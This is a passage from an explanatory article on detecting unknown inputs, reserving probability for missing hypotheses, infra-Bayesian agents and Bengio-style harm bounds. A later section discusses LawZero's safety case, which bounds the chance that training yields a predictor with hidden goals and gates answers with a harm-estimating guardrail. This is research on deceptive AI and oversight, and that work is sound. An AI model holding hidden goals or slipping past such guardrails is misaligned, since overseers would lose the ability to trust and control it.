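Suppose the gecko's logits are so far from the mouse center that the curve gives a 90% probability that the gecko is an outlier. To keep the arithmetic short, the table revises only the top label.

| Label | Logit | Softmax | Revised logit | OpenMax |
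|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 4 | 87% | 0.4 | 3% |
| Cockroach | 2 | 12% | 2 | 16% |
| Fly | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Unknown | none | none | 3.6 | 79% |

The 79% measures how strange the input is, on a scale from zero to one. It isn't a reserved probability that the data has raised, because the calculation doesn't account for how often unknown animals visit kitchens.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 50,000 pictures from the known categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are unrecognizable to people but which networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. These results are dated because the network was AlexNet, which labeled only about 57% of the known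 pictures correctly.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only when distance is measured between logits. The paper also found that OpenMax has trouble rejecting unknown categories that resemble known ones. An unknown kind of shark, for example, produces logits much like those of a known shark, so OpenMax will probably accept it.

### Setting a threshold and scoring a detector

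To choose a threshold, the designer can keep some pictures of known animals out of training, run the detector on them, and pick the score that 95% of them exceed. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about 5% of future pictures of known animals, as long as they resemble the ones kept out. This procedure needs no pictures of unknown animals, so it gives no estimate of how many unknown animals the detector will catch.

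Researchers evaluate a detector on a test set of unknown inputs. A common measure is the share of these inputs that the detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. A lower share is better. Researchers call this FPR@95, for "false positive rate", because they count an accepted input as a positive. "Miss rate" is a clearer name when the purpose is to catch unknowns.

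Another measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input from a known category is scored as more likely to be known than a randomly chosen input from an unknown category. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

### When unknown inputs are rare

Neither measure takes account of how common unknown inputs are. Suppose 1% of the inspectorate's pictures show an unknown animal, and its detector catches 95% of these with 5% false alarms. Out of 10,000 pictures:

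- 100 show unknown animals, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 show known animals, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right, and the share falls further when unknown inputs are rarer.

| Share of unknown inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

When 1% of inputs come from unknown categories, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to just under 1% and the detector still caught the same share of unknown inputs.

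Whether 16% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. An employee who checks only the flagged pictures looks at 590 instead of 10,000 and misses only five of the 100 unknown animals. But the detector is useless if each alarm closes a kitchen. The designer therefore needs to estimate how common unknown inputs are before choosing a threshold, and can do so by applying the Good–Turing estimate to a log of identified animals.

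### Results depend on the unknowns in the test

A 95% catch rate is also optimistic for difficult inputs. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a test from labeling errors in ImageNet itself. They found 655 pictures that show something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labeled "electric ray". They then tried 21 detectors on several networks. For one of the most accurate networks, the lowest miss rate that any of the 21 achieved varied enormously between tests:

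| Unknown inputs | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a test set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they come from the best detector for each test, chosen after the results were known, and a designer has to choose one in advance. But the Fi-ImageNet pictures are unusually hard, since people had already accepted each one as a known category when they assembled ImageNet. If the inspectorate's unknown animals were this hard to detect, its detector would catch only 35 of the 100, and fewer than 7% of its alarms would be correct.

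Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, cautioned that a detector can look better than it is if the designer tests it with only two data sets, one of known inputs and one of outliers, because the outliers it encounters in use may differ from those in the test.

A faulty test can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated office memos as the unknown category, but the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's examples of known inputs included them too, so it was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911.

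### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better tests and scores cannot solve the basic problem. The designer wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but detectors check for something else, which can give a different answer. Distance-based detectors check whether the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to its logits, are unusual, and logit-based detectors check whether the network is unsure which known label to choose.

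A network learns features that separate its known categories, and training doesn't reward it for learning any others. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The traits that distinguish a cat from a truck also apply to a dog, so the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

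A network's uncertainty about labels is an unreliable sign that an input belongs to an unknown category. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain objects from several categories, which makes the network unsure. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, as they were about known pictures. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores had an average miss rate of over 60%.

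To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both known and unknown inputs, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still made errors, which no distance-based detector using the same features could avoid. But it did much better than real detectors because it could learn which features mattered. These features differ from one kind of unknown input to another, so a designer who does not know which kind the system will encounter cannot select them in advance.

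They considered several remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most tests. But it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered pictures of known categories, which a good classifier should still recognize.
- **An "unseen" label.** They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It then put bottles and cans under "unseen" correctly, but not hamsters and mice.
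- **Uncertainty about the weights.** Bayesian methods and groups of separately trained networks measure how far the data leave the right weights in doubt. This doubt shrinks as known examples accumulate, although unknown categories do not become any rarer.
- **Larger networks.** These help, but even a very large network trained on internet-scale data left over 5% error from overlapping features on a hard test.

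Li and colleagues show that learning the probability of the inputs themselves is not enough either. Suppose readings from known sources follow a bell curve around 0, and those from unknown sources follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. A perfect model of the known readings assigns the same low probability to −2 and 2. Yet a reading of 2 is much more likely to come from an unknown source, while −2 almost certainly comes from a known one. By Bayes' rule, the designer also needs the probability of the reading given an unknown source. This is the likelihood of "something else", which Barnard said nobody could supply.

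Other research supports the claim that training determines what a detector can find. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same design but different training, and found that accuracy on known categories did not reliably predict how well detectors worked. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves, for an idealized form of training, that a network trained on only one domain, such as X-rays, discards the information that identifies the domain. Knowing that a picture is an X-ray does not help the network diagnose a disease, but without that information it may fail to reject a picture that is not an X-ray.

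Failures to recognize inputs from outside a system's domain may be easier to fix than failures to recognize unfamiliar categories within it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a separate, broadly trained network as a detector on eight single-domain datasets. The detector missed only 1% of inputs from outside the domain but 81% of those from unfamiliar categories within it. The paper calls the second problem "largely unsolved".

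Balachandran replies to Li and colleagues that some reported failures come from badly built tests, as with the memos, and that fixing the test removes them. Balachandran presents this finding as complementary to theirs. In 19 settings without the test fault, a classifier given labeled examples of the unknown inputs separated them well, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors without such examples still did worse.

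The "wrong question" objection is not a strong enough reason to give up on detectors. A smoke alarm doesn't measure fire directly, but it is useful because fires usually produce smoke. Similarly, the 1.2% miss rate on plants shows that unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce unusual features. The objection does rule out quoting a detector's miss rate without describing the unknown inputs used to measure it. For example, an inspectorate that has tested its camera on moths has learned little about how often the camera would miss geckos.

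### Labels in open text

Vision-language models can compare a picture with any phrase, but each comparison is still limited to the list of phrases somebody supplies. These models learn from pictures with captions. They turn the picture and each phrase into lists of numbers and calculate how similar they are, so the user can add "gecko" to the labels without retraining the model. One of the supplied phrases always matches best, even when none of them describes the picture.

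One way to detect unknowns is to supply extra "negative" labels outside the known categories. The score is the share of the total match that goes to known labels:

score = match with known labels / (match with known labels + match with negative labels)

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this on Fi-ImageNet-1k with different sets of negative labels. The table gives miss rates for the best of eight models and the average of all eight.

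| Negative labels | Best model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike any known label | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known labels, suggested by a language model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 6.0% | 13.8% |

When given the names of the unknown categories, the best model separated nearly all the unknown pictures from the known ones. Its features were therefore good enough, but it had lacked the names. This result qualifies Li and colleagues' point about overlapping features, at least for models with such broad training. It also confirms that a detector works far better when somebody knows what the unknown inputs are. Asking a language model to name closely related categories helps, but even the best model still misses about half of the unknown pictures.

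Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Remains OOD?* which concepts such models can recognize at all. Their test, OODConceptBench, has 30,752 pictures for 560 phrases in seven groups, including fictional things, culturally specific things and fine-grained textures. A model counts as recognizing a concept if its score for how well the picture matches the correct phrase is above a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each model, so that only about 5% of ordinary pictures would match any of the phrases by mistake.

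None of the 37 models, released between 2021 and 2025, recognized more than 80% of the pictures. The best model recognized 59.6% of a harder subset of 14,285 pictures. The average recognition rate across all models on this subset ranged from 24.6% for fine-grained categories and textures to 68.9% for fictional things.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that later models are not necessarily better. On the full set, average recognition was 61.6% for models from 2021, 73.6% for 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025. This is weak evidence about progress, because the groups are small and uneven. The 2025 group consists of four versions of one model, and the 2023 average includes an experimental model that recognized only 1.3%. The harder subset is even less suitable for comparing years, because Luo and colleagues selected pictures that a 2021 model rated as poor matches for their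 phrases. The test also does not show whether a model would abstain or make a false commitment when it fails to recognize a picture.

Adapting a model to a list of categories can make it worse at recognizing categories missing from that list. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, consider researchers who have thousands of unlabeled wildlife pictures and a list of the species they want to monitor. In a common method, the model labels each picture with a name from the list, and the researchers then train it on its most confident labels. If the list omits a species, the model labels some pictures of that species as a listed one, and the training reinforces the mistake. When the researchers later add the missing name, the adapted model still tends to choose the listed species.

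To account for categories without names, Qin and colleagues convert every picture into the kind of representation the model uses for text, sort the results into twice as many clusters as there are listed names, and use the clusters as extra labels during training. On a collection of textures, their method's accuracy on the omitted categories was ten percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. But it discards clusters with very few pictures, to avoid training on noise, so it could miss a rare species.

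### New kinds of noise in gravitational-wave detectors

Rejecting an input is more useful if somebody then finds out what it was. In the Gravity Spy project, volunteers help sort glitches, short bursts of noise that can hide or imitate gravitational waves in the LIGO detectors. They look at pictures of the glitches and choose from a list of known types or answer "none of the above". They can also group similar glitches that fit no known type and propose new types, which scientists can investigate and add to the list.

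In a 2021 paper on LIGO's third observing run, Siddharth Soni and colleagues described two such additions, called Fast Scattering (or Crown) and Low-frequency Blips. Volunteers and detector specialists supplied the training examples, and the project retrained its neural network with the new labels. Fast Scattering, which was found through a label for unknown glitches, accounted for 27% of the glitches at the detector in Livingston, Louisiana, more than any other type. The researchers linked it to ground motion, which gave engineers a cause to work on.

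### The pedestrian in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 110 meters away at the car's speed of 45 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

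Investigators found that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers, Smart Cities Dive reported. The system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) also reported, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The system had a category for pedestrians but lacked the hypothesis that one might be crossing at that place, so it tried other labels, including "other", for an object it had already detected. An "other" label therefore gives no protection by itself, because the system also has to predict where an unidentified object might go and leave room for it.

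Classification was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have fixed this gap in the model class, but a car will also encounter objects that no revision has anticipated.

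## Choosing actions when the missing hypotheses are unknown

A car that cannot classify the object in front of it still has to brake, steer or drive on. Decision theory ordinarily ranks actions by expected value, the average of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. A system that reserves probability for "something else" cannot calculate that average, because the probability of each outcome given "something else" is unknown. Tempering the posterior does not help, since it leaves missing hypotheses at zero probability. Several methods use the worst outcome instead of the average.

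### Valuing the reserve at the worst outcome

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber studied data in which a small share of the observations could come from any source at all. Statisticians call this the contamination model, and it has nothing to do with the food inspector's contaminated strips. Applied to decisions, it gives the system's own model a probability of 1 − ε and gives ε, the reserve, to anything at all. An action is then worth

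(1 − ε) × its expected value under the model + ε × its worst outcome

The lower expectation of an action is its expected value under the worst probability distribution still allowed. Here, that distribution puts all the probability reserved for missing hypotheses on the worst outcome.

Suppose an action is worth 1 on average if the model is right, but could lead to a disaster worth −1,000. Another action is worth 0.6 whatever happens. The first action's lower expectation is (1 − ε) − 1,000ε, or 1 − 1,001ε.

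| Reserve, ε | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 0.04% | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| 1% | −9.01 | 0.6 |

The safe action is better once ε exceeds 0.4/1,001, or about 0.0004. The inspectorate's 15% reserve for its new test strips was about 375 times this threshold, so a decision like this one would be the same whether the right figure was 10% or 20%.

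The designer no longer needs a likelihood for the catch-all but does need a value for the worst outcome, and the choice of action is just as sensitive to that value. If the designer values the disaster at −1,000,000, the safe action is preferred once ε passes 0.0000004. The rule is also very pessimistic, because many missing hypotheses would make no difference to the outcome or would improve it.

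### When every action could end in disaster

The safe action won because its value was fixed at 0.6 even if the model was wrong. If the missing hypotheses can be anything at all, the safe action could also lead to a disaster worth −1,000. Both actions then lose the same 1,000ε, so the reserve has no effect on the choice and the risky action wins at every ε below one. At ε = 1 both actions are worth −1,000, and the rule gives no guidance. An unrestricted worst case therefore doesn't help choose between actions unless it is worse for one than for another.

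A designer can limit what the missing hypotheses may predict. If they give the risky action at most a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise a value of 1, the safe action is better only when the reserve exceeds about 4%. But the 1% limit needs a justification. In research on robust learning, the usual limit is a fixed distance from a central model, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. A typical use is training a robot in a simulator before it works in the real world. This assumes that the simulator is close enough to reality, and a reserve is supposed to protect against that kind of assumption being wrong.

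Another option is a default action that is safe under almost any hypothesis. For a chatbot, withholding an answer is usually safe, but a car on a motorway has no comparable default, since stopping suddenly can cause a crash.

The system can also ask a person. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, and the person would recognize a coming disaster and switch to the safe action. Asking is then worth 0.9 if the model is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, so it is the best choice for any reserve between about 0.01% and 75%. If the person recognizes only nine in ten disasters, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%. Asking is therefore valuable mainly when the person knows of hypotheses the system lacks.

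### Infra-Bayesianism

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed a general theory of learning and acting for agents whose model class does not contain the true hypothesis. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a set of probability distributions. "Partial hypothesis" is a clearer name, because such a set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. This makes it less definite than the hypotheses in the food inspector's class.

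The traffic app whose forecasts changed drivers' behavior could use a partial hypothesis such as "The road is clear on 95% of nights." This allows every distribution with that property, whatever happens at rush hour. The agent values an action at its lower expectation over this set of distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy compares this to imagining an adversary who picks a distribution from the set.

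The agent can still have an ordinary prior over several partial hypotheses, and it assumes the worst only within each one. This partly answers the objection about unrestricted worst cases, because a partial hypothesis can limit how often disasters happen. If the data support that hypothesis, the agent can learn to rely on the limit.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses a bet to show what a set of distributions can express that a single distribution cannot. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Omega chooses one and offers Bob a bet on the answer. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, and he may decline the bet.

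Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob must assign "yes" or "no" a probability of at least one half. He therefore expects to earn at least five cents by betting on the more probable answer, so he always bets. But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question and picks one he would get wrong, if there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. He could avoid this only by believing that the right answer depends on his bet.

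Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of probability distributions covering every way Omega might choose the questions. For any betting plan, the set includes a distribution under which Omega picks the questions she would get wrong. Betting therefore has a negative lower expectation, so she declines.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent can abandon a good plan halfway through if it updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each one separately and then taking the worst case.

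A variation on a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows the problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win a dollar. If it is not, you are told so and then bet on red or black, again for a dollar.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. That plan wins on black or yellow, so its chance of winning is exactly 60/90. The plan to bet on red wins on red or yellow, so its chance could be as low as 30/90 if there are no yellow balls.

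If you then learn that the ball is not yellow and update each possible mix separately, red has a chance of at least one third, but black's chance could be zero, since there may be no black balls. You would switch to red and abandon the better plan.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping account of the outcomes that the observation ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution with a scale and an offset:

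value = scale × expected value + offset

After an observation, the agent:

1. keeps the part of each distribution that agrees with the observation, without scaling it back up to one;
2. adds the expected value of the ruled-out outcomes to the offset;
3. rescales the whole set so that a certain payoff of zero is worth zero and a certain payoff of one is worth one.

In the urn, the ruled-out outcome is yellow. Its contribution is the share of yellow balls, which differs from one mix to another.

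| After "not yellow" | No black balls | 30 black | 60 black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, mixes updated separately | 100% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Black, mixes updated separately | 0% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Red, with yellow carried forward | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Black, with yellow carried forward | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The agent sticks with black. A prize it can no longer win still affects its bet, because ignoring that prize would make it depart from the plan it would have chosen in advance. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four simple test problems, where their agent behaved identically to a Bayesian one.

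### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms. In one problem, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities within these ranges every round. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have done the same, and the only difference was that the infra-Bayesian agent did not need a prior.

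The trap bandit was a harder test. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a risky world, an agent could also lose 1,000 by pulling the better arm. The reported results are for runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of the trapped arm. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse of the two kinds of world when it valued each arm. Regret is how much less reward an agent could expect than someone who knew the world and made the best choice.

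| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, which means it typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian suffered a catastrophe in 1.5% of those runs, but the resulting loss averaged about 15 per run, so it still did better overall.

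The Bayesian's failure in risky worlds depended on how wrong its prior was. With a 1% prior, it expected the trap to reduce its reward by about 0.1 per pull, less than the 0.4 it gained from the better arm. If its prior had been above about 4%, it would have avoided the better arm after identifying it.

More importantly, every agent's model class contained both kinds of world, so the trial tested a badly weighted prior, not a missing hypothesis. If the trap had been on the worse arm, a possibility no agent considered, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution would have led it to pull that arm repeatedly.

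Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but they had told it the payoffs and the accuracy, so this test didn't involve missing hypotheses either.

### What infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee

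Appel and Kosoy proved more general results about agents that learn in this way. Each of their models gives a set of distributions over outcomes for every action. The actual distribution can be any member of that set and can change from round to round, even in response to the agent's past behavior. For a household robot, a model could give definite probabilities for how objects move while leaving people's behavior largely unspecified.

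The standard they use is the maximin value, the highest average reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the model. Regret is the shortfall from that standard in the worst case that the model allows. They bound it in two settings, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors:

- When rewards depend linearly on the action, regret grows like √*T* over *T* rounds. An earlier bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions in the model class, and theirs grows only in proportion to it.
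- When the agent moves between *S* states, with *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, regret over *T* episodes is about *H*√(*S*³*AT*). The earlier bound was *H*²∛(*SAT*²).

In the second setting, running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the new bound on the average shortfall per episode to a tenth, compared with about a fifth for the old bound. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can match its dependence on *T*.

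These guarantees still require a weaker form of realizability. At least one model in the class must be true, meaning that nature always stays within its sets. A designer can ensure this by adding a model under which anything can happen, but the maximin value of that model is the worst possible reward. Several models can be true at once, and the agent eventually does about as well as the most favorable of them guarantees. The class therefore needs a true model that is specific enough to be useful. This is easier to satisfy than requiring the class to contain the full truth, because the model can leave unspecified whatever the designer does not understand.

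### A bound on the probability of harm

Some systems need only a check on actions that another system proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which, and that member could lose a vote on whether an action is harmful. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the correct member's, so an action is safe enough if even the highest estimate is acceptably low.

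A system that weighs thousands of theories will usually have some that predict disaster from any action. It therefore has to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one:

1. Rank the theories by posterior. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
2. Consider the true theory's posterior. If the data come from that theory, one divided by its posterior does not grow on average, like the inspector's winnings in a fair bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δ times its prior.
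3. Set α lower than δ times the true theory's prior. The combined posterior in step 1 is never more than one, so the true theory stays on the list.
4. For each proposed action, find the highest probability of harm among the theories on the list. The true probability cannot be higher as long as the true theory is there. Block the action if this figure exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α has to be below 0.005. An inspectorate that uses α = 0.004 to decide whether a restaurant may reopen might have these theories, with invented figures:

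| Theory | Posterior | Chance that diners fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| A broken fridge, now repaired, caused the problem | 90% | 1% |
| A cook carries the infection | 9% | 20% |
| The water supply is infected | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of illness is 3.3%, so a check that compared this average with a 5% limit would let the restaurant reopen. The cautious check keeps it closed because all three theories stay on the list, which makes the bound 60%.

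Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a ten-armed bandit that exploded if a reward was too high. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 equally probable theories. With α close to zero, the check blocked almost every action. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a check that used the average. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, because the true theory's prior is only 1/1,024. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the estimates for dangerous actions were usually too low.

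Their list of open problems includes this excessive caution, and they suggest that a human mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might reduce it.

### If the true theory has no prior probability

The guarantee depends on the third step. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the second step shows only that its posterior never falls below zero, and the third step would require α to be below zero, which is impossible.

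Suppose the food inspector's proposed action is to close the restaurant, and the harm is closing a careful kitchen. After five positive dishes, the theory that the kitchen is careless has a posterior probability of 99.99997%. With α = 0.004, it is the only theory on the list, and under it the probability of harm is zero. But if the strips are contaminated, her results are not evidence about the kitchen, and closing it would be a mistake half the time.

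Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that with independent observations, the posterior still settles on the theories closest to the true one, even though the true one is missing. This does not restore the bound, because the inspector's closest theory, that the kitchen is careless, gives the wrong estimate of harm.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that the guarantee disappears entirely in such cases and that checking the condition is as hard as the original problem. Knowing that an open-ended system has a correct theory requires knowing that its model of the world is adequate, and a safety guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

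This is right about the theorem, but a check can be useful under weaker assumptions. It works whenever some theory on the list gives the action at least as high a probability of harm as the truth does, even if that theory is false. For example, considering "the laboratory mixed up the samples" would have alerted the inspector just as well as considering "the strips are contaminated". A designer can therefore search for pessimistic theories without knowing which is correct. However, the proof does not guarantee that a false theory will stay on the list as data arrive.

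*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) discusses a related failure, in which a neural network misses a theory that an exact calculation would show to be plausible. Bengio calls this the "really serious danger" because sampling theories from the network will not reveal the ones it never produces. He proposes ensuring that the network covers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. That would be a large improvement, but it would not have helped Lord Kelvin, because nobody in his time knew about radioactive heating.

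### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, published a safety case for a system it calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns to match a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

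The paper explicitly requires realizability: every causal model in the class must have a positive prior, and at least one must be correct. It justifies this by noting that the models can use language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so the class could express every known scientific model. Solomonoff's list of all computable hypotheses is appealing for the same reason and has the same limitation. A theory can have a positive prior in the formal definition even if the trained network never generates it. In LawZero's design, a learned component called the Explainer proposes a small set of statements relevant to a question, and the system can average over those.

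The main safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor must misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

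The theorem measures danger using the posterior rather than the true probabilities, so a predictor that matches the posterior exactly counts as safe if its use is safe under the posterior. The paper acknowledges that the posterior may be wrong when the model class is misspecified, and that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

This gap matters because a missing hypothesis can cause many errors at once. If no theory with appreciable weight includes a certain hazard, the predictor will underestimate the risk in every related question, even without a hidden goal coordinating the errors. The argument that coordinated errors are rare does not apply, because the errors are already in the posterior that the predictor is meant to match. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the case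 as resting on assumptions and excludes "one-off honest mistakes", but a missing hypothesis can produce honest mistakes that recur in thousands of answers.

A designer who adds a reserve to such a guardrail has to be careful where to put it. Suppose the predictor gives harm a probability of 1% if the system releases an answer and 0.1% if it withholds it, so releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about ten. Adding a 10% reserve to both options, and counting all of it as harm, raises these probabilities to 10.9% and 10.1%. Releasing the answer then raises the odds by only 9%, so the guardrail is less likely to block it. If the reserve is added only to the release option, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by about 120. Treating the options differently is justified only if withholding the answer would stay safe under hypotheses that nobody has stated. Bengio, Richardson and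 colleagues likewise assume that withholding is the conservative option, and they note that a system that takes actions needs a safe default of its own.

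## Training language models to leave room for missing answers

A guardrail can include a reserve only if the model behind it outputs one. Whether a language model does this depends on its output format and what its training rewards.

### A format with no place for a reserve

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes an agent that tries to discover the laws of motion in an invented universe. Language models in five roles, such as theorist and contrarian, study the paths of two bodies and propose laws. With each proposal, a model must list the candidates it considered, up to five in the published examples, and give them probabilities that sum to 1, within a tolerance of 0.001.

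A model could still reserve probability by naming one of its candidates "something else", since the names are free text, but the prompts never suggest it. Even in the contrarian's prompt, spreading probability out means spreading it over the candidates considered. The true law includes a force that depends on a hidden property of each body. A model whose candidates all omit that property still has to divide all the probability among them, as the food inspector did.

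One extra field would solve the problem. In this invented example, the first line follows the current format and the second adds a 10% reserve:

```
{"posterior": {"law A": 0.70, "law B": 0.30}}
{"posterior": {"law A": 0.63, "law B": 0.27}, "unlisted": 0.10}
```

The instruction would then require all the numbers, including "unlisted", to sum to 1. The model could also adjust this field in response to evidence that the system already collects. In one run, a program fitted the proposed laws to the data and reported that the best one explained about 94% of the motion and the remainder was systematic. This fit is a kind of predictive check, and its result is a good reason to raise the reserve.

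Models that are given the option to answer "unknown" don't always use it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 invented species and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. Individual models classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species anyway.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

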